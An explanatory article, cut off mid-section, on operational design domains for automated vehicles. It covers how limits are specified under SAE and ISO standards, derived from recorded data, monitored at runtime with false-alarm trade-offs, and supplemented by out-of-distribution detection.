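# Operating limits that an autonomous system must enforce itself, and environments that cannot be fully specified

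## What is an operational design domain, and who used to enforce it?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions that engineers designed an automated system for, such as certain places, roads, weather, speeds, traffic and times of day. The term comes from driving automation, where the usual definition is in *J3016* (2021), a vocabulary maintained by SAE International, an association of engineers. *J3016* defines an ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". The conditions can require some things to be present, such as good lane markings, and others to be absent, such as roadworks. The first edition used the term "driving mode", which SAE International later dropped because it left out many of the conditions that matter.

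The maker of a robotaxi, a taxi with no driver, might limit it to a mapped part of one city, to 30 miles per hour and to weather short of heavy rain. Real services have had similar limits. In 2021, The Robot Report wrote, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) let Cruise carry passengers in five cars around certain parts of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 mph, in light rain and fog. The company proposes such limits itself. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, describes a driverless permit as covering a designated area under conditions that the operator has identified, and calls the area and conditions together the operational design domain (ODD).

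The limits apply jointly, so the robotaxi is outside its ODD if it is one street beyond the map, even on a dry night at 25 mph. That street may be no harder to drive than the last one on the map, but nobody has undertaken to show that the car is safe outside its ODD. SAE International notes that a maker may set a limit for business reasons, such as revenue or risk management, as well as technical ones.

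### The domain and the wider world

The operational domain is everything the vehicle can actually meet in the world, whether or not anyone designed it for that: snow, floods, street parades, the roads beyond the map. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that the SAE definition never relates the ODD to this wider domain, and supplies the relation in set notation. List the attributes that describe the surroundings, A₁ to Aₙ, and give each a set of possible values, D₁ to Dₙ. The operational domain is then every combination of values,

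OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ,

and the ODD of a particular vehicle is a subset of it. Suppose three attributes describe the robotaxi's situation: on or off the map, speed in mph, and rain (none, light or heavy). Its ODD is then {on the map} × [0, 30] × {none, light}. New sensors could change that subset while the city stayed exactly as it was.

The product contains only the attributes that somebody chose to list, and people choose differently. Shakeri observes that some standards might count the type of asphalt as relevant because it affects handling, while others would leave it out as too fine a detail. In the three-attribute description, a street flooded by a burst main on a dry night has the same coordinates as any other street on a dry night, so no limit written over those attributes can exclude the flooded street without excluding the others.

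An ODD exit is a change from conditions inside the ODD to conditions outside it, whether or not the system detects the change. Some exits are easy to foresee, such as reaching the edge of the map. Others arise during a trip, as when light rain turns heavy. SAE International says a brief change in conditions need not count as an exit, because the automated system determines when a change calls for a response. One of its examples is a motorway feature that needs visible lane lines. The feature uses a digital map or the car in front to get through a short faded stretch, and asks a human to take over when the lines disappear for longer. This flexibility is reasonable, since a car that stopped at every worn line would be dangerous, but it means that in borderline cases the system itself determines whether it has exceeded its limits.

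### Who supervises, and who takes over

How much a missed ODD exit matters depends on who is supervising the driving. SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full), and the relevant differences between them here are who supervises the driving and who performs the fallback. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) defines the fallback as the response to an ODD exit or to a failure that prevents the system from driving reliably. A human who performs the fallback may continue driving manually or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. An automated driving system (ADS), meaning hardware and software that can perform the whole driving task, performs the fallback by reaching a minimal risk condition.

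| | Who supervises | Who performs the fallback | Who keeps the vehicle inside its ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance (Levels 1–2) | The driver, at all times | The driver | The driver |
| Conditional automation (Level 3) | No human; one must be ready to take over | That human, on request | The system, which must ask in time |
| High automation (Level 4) | No human | The system | The system |
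| Full automation (Level 5) | No human | The system | No ODD limit applies |

A driver-assistance feature has an ODD too. Its engineers may have meant it only for motorways, but the definitions of Levels 1 and 2 don't require it to refuse to operate on a country road. The driver decides whether engaging it is appropriate. According to a note in SAE International's text, Level 3 and 4 features, unlike those below them, are designed to "monitor and enforce their ODD limitations" and to prevent operation outside them. This is self-enforcement, in which the system, rather than a human operator, keeps operation within the limits and responds if it passes them.

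A Level 3 system still relies on a person as its fallback. After requesting a takeover, it keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the person then takes the wheel or stops the car. If that person has fallen asleep, the system has no fallback, although some vehicles have a separate function that stops them in their lane. A Level 4 system may also alert a passenger as the motorway ends, but safety cannot depend on a response, because the passenger is allowed to be asleep.

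The automation level alone is a poor measure of how hard the task is. Airport shuttles have operated at Level 4 for decades, on fixed courses behind physical barriers that keep out traffic and most of the weather. Those barriers do much of the enforcing of the shuttles' operating limits, whereas a robotaxi has neither barriers nor a driver to enforce its limits. Even a Level 5 vehicle, which by definition has no ODD limit, would have to pull over and wait in a white-out or on a flooded road, as a competent human would.

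A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. It might mean parking on the shoulder with the hazard lights on, or just stopping in the lane. The name can mislead, because the smallest risk available at that moment may still be large. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish it from a "safe state", which poses no unreasonable risk. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. Under their assumptions, this response was unsafe. For the UN's 2026 regulation on automated driving, an amendment listed on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle rules, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with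 the more modest "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

### What the operator used to do

For most of the history of engineering, the operator kept a machine within its limits. A pilot declines to fly into a forecast storm, a driver pulls over when heavy rain hides the road, and a doctor recognises that a device which suits most people does not suit a particular patient. Safety engineers could rely on such people without saying much about them. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites the British defence standard Def Stan 00-56, which limits its safety argument to a given application in a given operating environment. According to the paper, keeping operation inside that environment was often left to the judgement of someone like the pilot.

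The driver's judgement also allowed the list of conditions to stay vague. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* gives an example from March 2024. Mercedes-Benz could deploy its system on named freeways, in daytime, at up to 40 mph, in "sufficient" weather, which excluded flooded highways, snowstorms, and heavy smoke, dust or fog. A driver recognizes heavy fog because they can't see through it, but software needs a measurable quantity, a sensor that can measure it, and a threshold.

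Operators also acted on things that no list contained. In one of Koopman and Widen's examples, a driver sees a large building on fire a few blocks ahead and takes another route to avoid the traffic around the fire engines. Human operators were in a position to notice such things, though they were fallible. Pilots do fly into storms, and Koopman and Widen grant that human drivers make every kind of mistake they report of automated cars.

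Without an operator, each of these acts of judgement has to become a requirement on the machine. The robotaxi must not start a trip that would leave the map. It must detect when the rain has become too heavy, and respond acceptably when an event suddenly forces it out of its ODD. Regulators have begun to put such requirements into rules. The California DMV approved new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Fredly (2026), *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. The rules require a manufacturer to identify the ODD. Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the manufacturer must also certify that it designed the vehicles to be incapable of autonomous operation outside that domain.

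A person still dispatches the robotaxi in the morning, and a remote assistant may advise it when it gets stuck, but a remote human is a poor substitute for one in the seat. Brettin and colleagues describe an automated car that meets a construction site outside its ODD and calls a remote operator, who guides it through. Halfway through, the connection degrades. The operator can no longer steer properly, and the automated system is in conditions it wasn't designed for, so neither may be able to bring the car to a proper stop. The vehicle therefore needs some response of its own, even when remote help is available.

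Two engineering tools take over part of the operator's work. The first is the runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether a stated condition still holds. Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain* describes a loop in which the system detects the actual conditions, continuously compares them with the written ODD, and triggers the fallback when they no longer match. The robotaxi's monitor compares the car's position with the map, its speed with the 30 mph limit, and some measure of rainfall with a threshold.

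The other tool is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. SAE International's levels cannot replace it, because they impose no requirements and the maker assigns a level according to what it intended the feature to do. Calling a car Level 4 therefore does not show that it enforces any limits. The definition of a safety case in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, comes from Def Stan 00-56 and keeps the restriction to "a given application in a given environment". According to Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, the maker of a vehicle with a defined ODD must demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The presence of a human driver used to supply most of the evidence for the last two.

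### Known limits and unlisted features

Two problems follow. The system must itself enforce the limits its designers have written down. Its designers also cannot list every feature of the world that affects safety, so some limits that matter will be missing.

The two problems need different remedies. Heavy rain belongs to the first, because everyone agrees that it matters and the difficulty is measuring it and responding in time. A downed power line across a dry, mapped street may belong to the second. If nobody thought to include it, every written condition holds, the monitor reports nothing, and the car drives on. Better sensors for the listed conditions would not help, and a longer list may still be incomplete. Hawkins finds it reassuring that the published catalogues of ODD attributes overlap substantially, but adds that none of them would claim to guarantee completeness. *Setting AI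 in context* (2022) attributes part of the problem to the SAE definition, which leaves open how to argue that an ODD is complete. Koopman and Widen argue that autonomous systems must be acceptably safe even in under-specified environments, where the designers have not identified and described every safety-relevant feature.

Machine-learning researchers use a similar word, "underspecification", for a different problem, in which many different models trained on the same data score equally well on the same test, so the test gives no basis for choosing among them. For example, two pedestrian detectors might each find 99 of 100 people in a test set, but disagree about someone in a long grey coat because one relies on the shape of legs and the other on the contrast between clothing and road. In this case the training and testing procedure is incomplete, whereas in an under-specified environment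 the description of the world is incomplete. That description would still be incomplete even if only one model could fit the data, or if engineers had written all the software by hand. The two problems can occur together, since a feature missing from the description is likely to be missing from the test as well. A team can check for the machine-learning problem by training several models and looking for inputs on which they disagree, but this does not help with a feature that all the models ignore.

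## How is a domain written down and checked while the system runs?

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), published in August 2023, is the international standard for writing down an ODD. It contains a taxonomy, which is a tree of attributes from which a manufacturer can choose, and rules for stating limits on those attributes. The tree has three main branches and developed from an earlier British one, BSI's *PAS 1883:2020 Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system* (2020).

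Roads, junctions, traffic lights and school zones are scenery elements, which have a fixed location. A drawbridge also counts as scenery because it stays in place, even though it opens and closes. Environmental conditions cover weather, particles in the air, lighting and connectivity. Dynamic elements move, and they include the automated vehicle itself, so its speed is an attribute of its ODD.

Each branch divides further. The drivable area, for example, has a type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and a surface, and lane markings may be clear, blurred, temporary or missing. The standard gives all attributes equal importance. Manufacturers may add their own if they can justify where they belong in the tree.

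The writer of an ODD must also give an objective measurement for each attribute, because ordinary words are too imprecise. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, classes rain as heavy above 7.6 millimetres an hour in its guide to describing an ODD (AVSC, 2020). A concept paper from ASAM, an association that sets standards for automotive software tools, gives an example in which heavy rain means more than 5 millimetres an hour with drops more than 1 millimetre across. A shower of 6 millimetres an hour with drops that large would be heavy by ASAM's example and moderate by AVSC's table.

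ISO acknowledges that no practical ODD will cover every attribute or event where a vehicle will operate, so it asks for an objective boundary and a fallback for when the vehicle crosses it. It also expects the vehicle to check current conditions against the written ODD, but the standard does not cover how to monitor them.

### Permitted, excluded and unlisted values

An ODD in this format consists of inclusions, exclusions and conditional statements. *Implementation aspects of Distributed ODD attribute Value Awareness* (Vreeswijk, Khastgir and colleagues, 2023), a report for Europe's road authorities, gives an example. The example ODD includes lanes at least 3.7 metres wide, excludes all roundabouts and all rain, and accepts roadworks on the condition that they are not in a lane.

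The line "Base state: Permissive" near the top of that example governs whatever the other lines leave out. A value that no line mentions is inside the ODD in permissive mode and outside it in restrictive mode. The example excludes even light rain, but the only snow it excludes is heavy snow, so read literally, it allows a vehicle to drive in moderate snow but not in light rain. This is probably an oversight in an illustration, but a real ODD could easily contain a similar one.

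In ASAM's concept paper, a blank ODD allows everything in the taxonomy in permissive mode and nothing in restrictive mode. ASAM gives the example of a permissive ODD that omits lane width. The system must then handle every width in the taxonomy, including lanes of 1.5 metres, which are narrower than an ordinary car. Restrictive mode seems the better default for a driverless vehicle, since forgetting an attribute then limits where the vehicle can operate instead of making it less safe. But a restrictive ODD is longer, because someone has to list every harmless thing the vehicle may encounter. ASAM recommends a mixture of the two modes, with explicit statements of what is allowed and what is excluded.

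The tree structure can also permit values that the manufacturer didn't list. Under ISO's rules, including a parent attribute also includes everything beneath it, so listing "rainfall" permits even the heaviest rain. A manufacturer whose system can cope only with light rain (below 2.5 millimetres an hour in ISO's example) has to specify that limit at the lower level.

Neither mode has any effect on something missing from the taxonomy, such as a downed power line. ASAM therefore defines an ODD as complete when it assigns every attribute of its taxonomy to the inside or the outside. In practice, every ODD is permissive about whatever its taxonomy omits.

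### A small domain, evaluated

In Shakeri's set notation, a specification picks out the ODD from all the combinations of attribute values. Each statement in it compares one attribute with one value, as in "speed ≤ 30", and the specification joins statements with "and" (∧) and "not" (¬). The ODD is then

ODD = {x ∈ OD : Spec(x) is true},

and monitoring means evaluating Spec at the current values.

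Real limits interact, so an ODD cannot be described by just a minimum and maximum for each variable. In ISO's example, a vehicle may travel at up to 70 km/h without rain but only up to 40 km/h with it. Shakeri leaves conditional statements to future work, but "not" and "and" are already enough to write the rain limit as ¬(raining ∧ speed > 40). Speed and rain are on different branches of ISO's taxonomy, so the tree alone cannot express the relation between them. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) makes the general point that describing an ODD takes more than tree-like structures, because the entities in it have logical relationships as well as properties.

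The robotaxi's ODD could have six attributes. The limits below are invented, except that the rain limit follows AVSC's threshold for heavy rain.

| Attribute | Permitted values | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Street | In the mapped service area | Map and the car's position |
| Speed | Up to 30 mph when dry, 20 mph in any rain | The car's own sensors |
| Rainfall | Below 7.6 mm an hour | The car's own sensors |
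| Visibility | At least 250 m | Sensors nearby, outside data further ahead |
| Roadworks | None in the lane | Outside data, then cameras at close range |
| Standing water | No deeper than 5 cm | Not observable from the car |

Written as a formula, the specification is

(street mapped) ∧ (speed ≤ 30) ∧ ¬(rain > 0 ∧ speed > 20) ∧ (rain < 7.6) ∧ (visibility ≥ 250) ∧ (no roadworks in lane) ∧ (water ≤ 5).

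Suppose the car sets out on a dry evening, stays on mapped streets throughout, and runs into worsening weather.

| Time | Speed (mph) | Rain (mm/h) | Visibility (m) | Roadworks in lane | Water (cm) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21:00 | 28 | 0 | 2,000 | None | 0 | Inside |
| 21:10 | 28 | 1 | 1,500 | None | 0 | Outside |
| 21:11 | 19 | 1 | 1,500 | None | 0 | Inside |
| 21:15 | 19 | 3 | 1,200 | None here, some ahead | 0 | Inside |
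| 21:20 | 19 | 6 | 600 | None | 0 | Inside |
| 21:22 | 19 | 6.8 | 500 | None | Unknown | Undetermined |
| 21:25 | 19 | 8 | 400 | None | 0 | Outside |

At 21:10 the rain and the speed are each within their own limits, but together they break the rule. The car can return to its operating domain by slowing down. By 21:25 the rain alone is too heavy, and no change of speed will bring the car back.

At 21:15 the city's data feed lists roadworks two streets ahead. The formula still gives "inside" because every current value is acceptable, but the planned route leads out of the ODD. The car can turn off before leaving the ODD if the system checks the route, as well as current conditions, against the specification.

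The water at 21:22 is a harder case. A camera can detect a sheet of water across an underpass but cannot measure its depth. The statement about depth therefore has no value, and since no other statement is false, the formula gives no answer. ASAM requires the language to turn every uncertain situation into a definite "in" or "out". Vreeswijk and colleagues do this cautiously, by treating operation as unsafe and therefore not possible whenever the system cannot obtain a value. That rule would stop the robotaxi at every large puddle.

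AVSC would object to using depth as an attribute, because it requires the ODD of a Level 4 vehicle to use terms "identifiable or inferable by the ADS". The designers could replace depth with something the car can check, for instance by marking underpasses that tend to flood on the map and closing them to the car after half an hour of rain. They could also train a monitor to infer the depth. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), a survey of monitors for neural networks, describes one method that generates training examples in simulation. The true state of the world is available in the simulator, so the specification can refer to events that the monitored system cannot observe, and the monitor learns which observable signals go with them. The monitor's accuracy is therefore limited by how realistically the simulator models water.

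An attribute for water lets the written ODD exclude section 1's flooded street, but the car still has no way to measure the depth.

### Deriving the domain from recorded data

So far, an expert has set the limits. That works when experts understand how the conditions interact, but often they don't, particularly with something as complex as weather. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the limits from recordings of acceptable operation.

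Each recorded situation is a point with one coordinate per attribute. The method places a smooth bump, called a kernel, on each point. The bump on recording aᵢ has height 1 at the recording itself and falls away with distance:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ ((xₖ − aᵢₖ) / wᵢₖ)²),

where k runs over the attributes and wᵢₖ is the width of the bump along attribute k. The total affinity of a new situation x, which expresses how far it belongs to the ODD, combines all N bumps:

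α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

A situation that scores 0.6 from each of two nearby recordings and 0 from the rest has an affinity of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. More nearby recordings can raise the affinity, but never above 1.

The algorithm sets the width of each bump from the data. A recording with close neighbours gets a bump wide enough to bridge the gaps between them, while an isolated one gets a narrow bump, so that a single odd trip extends the ODD only slightly. If the engineers also have examples of forbidden situations, the algorithm checks the affinity at each. Where the affinity exceeds a cap, the algorithm repeatedly shrinks whichever bump contributes most until the affinity falls below the cap.

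The engineers must still choose a threshold ζ, and x counts as inside the ODD when α(x) ≥ ζ. They hold back some of the acceptable recordings and decide what share of acceptable situations they are willing to exclude wrongly. They then use the held-back recordings to calculate ζ. This guarantees that, on average, no more than the chosen share of future acceptable situations will be wrongly excluded, as long as those situations resemble the recordings.

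An alternative is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the recordings. Hulls work poorly when attributes depend on one another. If the robotaxi was recorded at up to 30 mph in dry conditions and up to 20 mph in wet conditions, the hull would also contain 24 mph in light rain, which the written rule forbids.

Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial ODDs whose true shape they knew. They scored each derived region by dividing the area it shared with the true region by the total area the two covered. On a banana-shaped region, the kernel method scored 0.775 and the hull 0.338. On two separate blobs, the scores were 0.855 and 0.488. On a ring, the kernel method scored 0.892 and the hull 0.898, but the hull's errors lay deep inside the hole, while the kernel method's were close to the edge.

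The new method was compared with established statistical methods for outlining a cloud of data, such as kernel density estimation. It came close to the best of them but did not clearly beat it. Its advantage is that the same recordings produce the same ODD, apart from rounding errors, in whatever order they arrive. This reproducibility matters to an auditor.

The results were much weaker with sparse data in five dimensions. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the overlap with the true region was at most 0.029 with the default rule for bump widths, compared with up to 0.591 with narrower bumps. The robotaxi's small ODD already has six attributes, and a real one could have dozens.

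Their real-world case was ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system under development, whose preliminary versions have a vertical and a horizontal part. The team built an ODD for the vertical part from 622,110 recorded states and one for the horizontal part from 385,925. They tested each ODD on a million points, half spread evenly over a range slightly wider than the permitted one and half scattered around the recorded states. The correct answers came from an independently known ODD.

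More than 99% of the points that the derived ODDs accepted were truly inside the permitted range. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of acceptable recordings, the vertical ODD accepted only 59.2% of the test points that were truly inside, and the horizontal one only 46.1%. The recordings contained no states from large parts of the permitted range, so the method treated those parts as outside. Wrongly excluding permitted states is safer than wrongly accepting forbidden ones, but an aircraft that obeyed such a boundary would be kept out of many states it could legitimately use.

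In a further test on the vertical part, the team removed a region from the data and measured how often each method wrongly accepted points from it. The convex hull accepted 54.7% of them and the kernel method accepted 4.2%. The kernel method's rate fell to 0.55% when it also had examples from the region marked as forbidden, but this requires someone to know already that the region is forbidden.

Christensen and colleagues say that a derived ODD reflects where the data are dense, not where operation is safe. If a fleet has often driven too fast in fog without crashing, the ODD will include driving too fast in fog. They did not test the method on mislabelled recordings or on conditions that change between development and use, and they offer the result as one piece of evidence within a wider safety case. The method also misses any hazard that does not show up in the recorded quantities.

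### Monitoring the stated conditions

A monitor for the robotaxi's written ODD repeats the table's evaluation many times a minute. The logic is trivial, and most of the difficulty is in the values it uses.

The choice of what to measure is also open. AVSC warns that an ODD may permit "moderate rain" although the vehicle never measures rainfall. The phrase can be a label, meant for people, for the degree to which rain obscures the sensors, in which case a monitor could check the sensors' effective range instead. The two measures can disagree, for instance when a lorry throws up spray after the rain has stopped. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) finds the same mismatch in the literature. Some monitors check variables of the whole system, others check the ranges and distributions of the data that reach a learned component, and the two boundaries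 do not always coincide. Out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data, belongs to the second group, while the monitor described here checks only stated attributes.

Measurements also have errors, and Shakeri leaves open how to handle them. Suppose the robotaxi's rain readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre an hour. If the alarm is set at the limit itself, 7.6, it will fail to sound half the time when the true rainfall is exactly 7.6. Setting the alarm two standard deviations lower, at 5.6, cuts that chance to about 2%, but the car will then often refuse to drive in rain of 6 or 7 millimetres an hour, which its ODD permits. A more precise sensor would let the car drive in more of that rain without any change to the ODD.

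Such a margin also gives the system time to respond. ISO wants monitoring to forecast when the system will reach a boundary, early enough for it to act, and Vreeswijk and colleagues note that prudent developers build in tolerance for the same reason. In the evening scenario, the rain stood at 6 millimetres an hour at 21:20 and was rising by 0.4 a minute. At that rate the limit was four minutes away, which is long enough to finish a short trip or find a parking place. A straight-line forecast like this will fail in a sudden cloudburst, so the car still needs a response that works without notice.

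Some limits can tolerate a short breach. ISO allows a manufacturer to add a duration to an attribute, and gives the example of a boundary at two minutes of heavy rain. Vreeswijk and colleagues recommend a time element for any attribute that might force an unplanned exit. Writing the duration into the ODD, rather than leaving it to the software, gives others a rule they can inspect and test. The manufacturer then has to show that the car is safe during those two minutes.

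A system can foresee many exits from its domain if the information arrives early enough. A car with a map can predict the end of a motorway, but dense fog may appear without warning. At 30 mph the robotaxi covers about 13 metres a second, so if its cameras recognise a fog bank at 150 metres, it has 11 seconds before reaching it. A message from a weather station when the fog is two kilometres away would give it about two and a half minutes.

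In what Vreeswijk and colleagues call "distributed ODD attribute value awareness", a vehicle gets information it cannot sense itself from roadside equipment, traffic centres or commercial services, and compares it with its own ODD. An earlier stage of their project, which consulted vehicle makers and road authorities, identified 40 highest-priority attributes. The largest group, with 16, concerned the surrounding environment. But the researchers expect vehicles to rely entirely on their own sensors in the near term, because the infrastructure is not ready. They favour a neutral third party to collect and pass on the data. Road operators also have limited knowledge of the vehicles' different ODDs, according to a European research project listed on CORDIS, the EU's project database, and so have little idea what to send.

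The specification from the NDS Association, which develops a map standard for vehicles, moves more of the work off the car. A remote system evaluates the conditions and marks each road or lane ALLOWED or PROHIBITED for a given automated system, and the car's software checks the mark before it activates. The remote system can draw on road closures, weather data and reports from other cars, and the car's software is simpler because it doesn't have to interpret the raw data. But an ALLOWED mark can go out of date, for example if a street floods while the connection is down, so the car would still need its own checks and each mark would need an expiry time.

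### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms, because a car that stays within its limits is almost always inside them. Take 100,000 minutes of driving, of which 100 are outside the ODD. Suppose a monitor gives one verdict per minute, catches 95% of the minutes outside, and raises a false alarm in 1% of the minutes inside. Over the whole period it produces

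- 95 true alarms (95% of 100),
- 5 misses,
- 999 false alarms (1% of 99,900).

Of 1,094 alarms, 95 are real, or 8.7%. The same figure follows from Bayes' rule, which weighs how well the evidence discriminates against how common the condition was to begin with:

P(outside | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087.

The absence of an alarm, by contrast, is very reliable, since the system is outside its domain in only 5 of the 98,906 minutes without one. A car that drives ten hours a day would have about six false alarms a day.

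Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alarm sets off. If the car merely slows down, six false alarms a day are a nuisance. If it stops in a live lane, each of them creates a hazard of its own. Engineers can move the alarm threshold, but every gain in one kind of error costs something in the other. With invented but plausible figures for two other thresholds, the trade looks like this:

| Alarm setting | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
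|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant (80% caught, 0.1% false) | 80 | 20 | 100 | 44% |
| Middle (95% caught, 1% false) | 95 | 5 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Sensitive (99% caught, 5% false) | 99 | 1 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

Moving from the reluctant setting to the middle one catches 15 more minutes outside the domain but adds 899 false alarms, or about 60 for each extra catch. Moving from the middle setting to the sensitive one catches 4 more and adds 3,996 false alarms, or 999 for each. The sensitive setting therefore makes sense only if a missed minute is at least 999 times as harmful as a false alarm. That may well be true when the response is to slow down gently, but it is much harder to believe when the response is an emergency stop. A single threshold is unlikely to suit every response, so a car could slow down on weak evidence and stop only on strong evidence.

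The same arithmetic applies to an ODD derived from data. Christensen and colleagues set their aviation threshold to exclude 10% of acceptable situations. At that rate, a monitor that checks once a minute would raise about 9,990 false alarms in the 99,900 minutes inside the ODD. They suggest using the gradual fall in affinity to define graded warning zones. With these, the car would not have to come to a full stop at every false alarm.

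Requiring several alarms in a row also helps, and it reduces rapid switching when a value hovers near its limit. If the errors in successive minutes were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur about once in a million tries. In practice errors tend to persist, because a dirty lens stays dirty, so the real improvement would be smaller. Correct alarms also take three minutes to arrive, and the chance of getting three in a row, again assuming independence, is 0.95³, or 86%.

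External data, such as a weather forecast, can make the monitor's alarms more reliable without any change to the sensor. The figure of 8.7% assumes that the car is outside its domain for only one minute in a thousand. On a night when storms are forecast, it is perhaps outside for one minute in ten. With the same error rates, the monitor would then give 95 true alarms and 9 false ones in 1,000 minutes, so 91% of its alarms would be correct. A car with access to the forecast could therefore lower its alarm threshold on stormy nights and raise it on clear ones.

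Such calculations depend on the base rate, or how often the car is outside its ODD, which is hard to measure because an exit that the monitor missed may leave no record. Counting by the minute also treats every missed minute as equally harmful, though a miss in the first minute of a flood may matter far more than one in the tenth.

### How much detail to write down

ISO lets whoever writes the ODD choose its level of detail, and Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* reports that no guidance exists for making that choice. It also points out that tasks such as hazard analysis and test scenario design need different amounts of detail about the same environment.

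A coarse ODD hides hazards. If the robotaxi's ODD permitted "urban roads" in "rain", it would be easy to read and monitor, but it would put a steep cobbled lane in a downpour in the same category as a wide avenue in drizzle. The robotaxi could pass its tests on the avenue without being tested on the lane. AVSC rejects road classes because officials assign labels such as "minor arterial" inconsistently, and the labels omit most of what matters to an automated vehicle. It recommends starting from specific mapped routes, whose blind turns and flood-prone dips the developer can examine one at a time. The developer then has to update the description as the routes change, and cannot reuse it as is in the next city.

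Validating a finer description takes much more data. Six attributes with three bands each have 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and with ten bands each they have a million. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe proposes linking every scenario in an ODD to the recordings that contain it, so that developers can check whether each scenario has enough data. If each combination needed 100 recordings, the coarser description would require 72,900 recordings and the finer one 100 million. Rabe's method removes combinations that cannot occur, such as a car crossing a motorway at right angles, but many rare but possible ones would remain.

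Distinctions can also be too fine for the sensors to detect reliably. With the rain sensor described above, a band half a millimetre wide would be nearly useless, because even when the true rainfall was in the middle of the band, the reading would fall inside it only about one time in five.

Using different levels of detail for different parts of the system can ease the conflict. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) gives each layer of an aircraft's design its own ODD, covering the conditions in which that layer should work. On the robotaxi, the ODD for the whole car might exclude heavy rain, while the ODD for its pedestrian detector sets limits on contrast and on water on the lens. Passengers and regulators could then read the car's ODD without the detail that engineers need for testing. For this to work, the developer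 would need evidence that the detector is within its limits whenever the car is within its own.

Within a layer, it is reasonable to distinguish two conditions only if the car would behave differently in each. Dry and wet conditions meet this test because they have different permitted speeds. Distinguishing 3 from 4 millimetres of rain an hour would add tests and alarms without any benefit, unless trials showed that the car's performance changed between them.

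## Can a system recognise a situation its designers did not foresee?

A monitor of stated attributes cannot detect a hazard that differs from ordinary driving only in a respect that nobody listed.

Koopman and Widen give two examples. If the training images contain too few people in yellow clothes, a learned system may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. The system may also classify the yellow tape around an emergency scene as flimsy plastic that cannot damage the car, which is accurate but misses that the tape means "keep out".

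For such cases, machine-learning researchers offer out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike a model's training data.

### How a detector scores an unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution detector calculates a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The simplest scores come from the model's own outputs. A classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs produces a raw number, or logit, for each class, and the softmax formula turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

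pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The detector takes the largest of these probabilities as its score. An image with logits of 4 and 1 scores 0.95, and one with logits of 1.2 and 1 scores 0.55, so a threshold of 0.7 would flag only the second image. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this simple method still performs about as well as its many successors.

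Other detectors use features, the numbers that a network computes just before its outputs. They store the average features μ_c of each class c and measure how far the features e(x) of a new input lie from the nearest average. A common measure is the (squared) Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c),

where Σ describes how widely the training data spread in each direction. A deviation counts for less in a direction where the training data already vary a lot.

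A third family estimates how probable an input is, given the training data. Some of these detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained only on familiar images tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as the score. Finally, engineers can train several models and flag inputs on which the models disagree.

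Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, survey dozens of such techniques. They distinguish detectors built into the model from separate ones that wrap around it. A built-in detector needs less computing, but its performance depends closely on the model it is supposed to check. Very few of the surveyed papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer give a worst-case time, which is needed for a moving vehicle.

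To test a detector, researchers mix familiar inputs with images from another collection, which count as novel. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen novel input a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Another measure is FPR@95, the share of novel inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. At that threshold, a detector checking ten familiar camera images a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

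Both measures depend on which novel images the researchers chose, and neither accounts for the consequences of errors. Hodge and colleagues argue that in a safety-critical system, it is more important to miss few novel inputs than to achieve a high AUROC, although too many false alarms would slow the system down and make its operators distrust it.

### Unfamiliar, outside the domain, or dangerous

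An alarm shows only that an input is unlike the training data. The input may or may not be outside the ODD, and it may or may not be dangerous, as some situations for the robotaxi illustrate.

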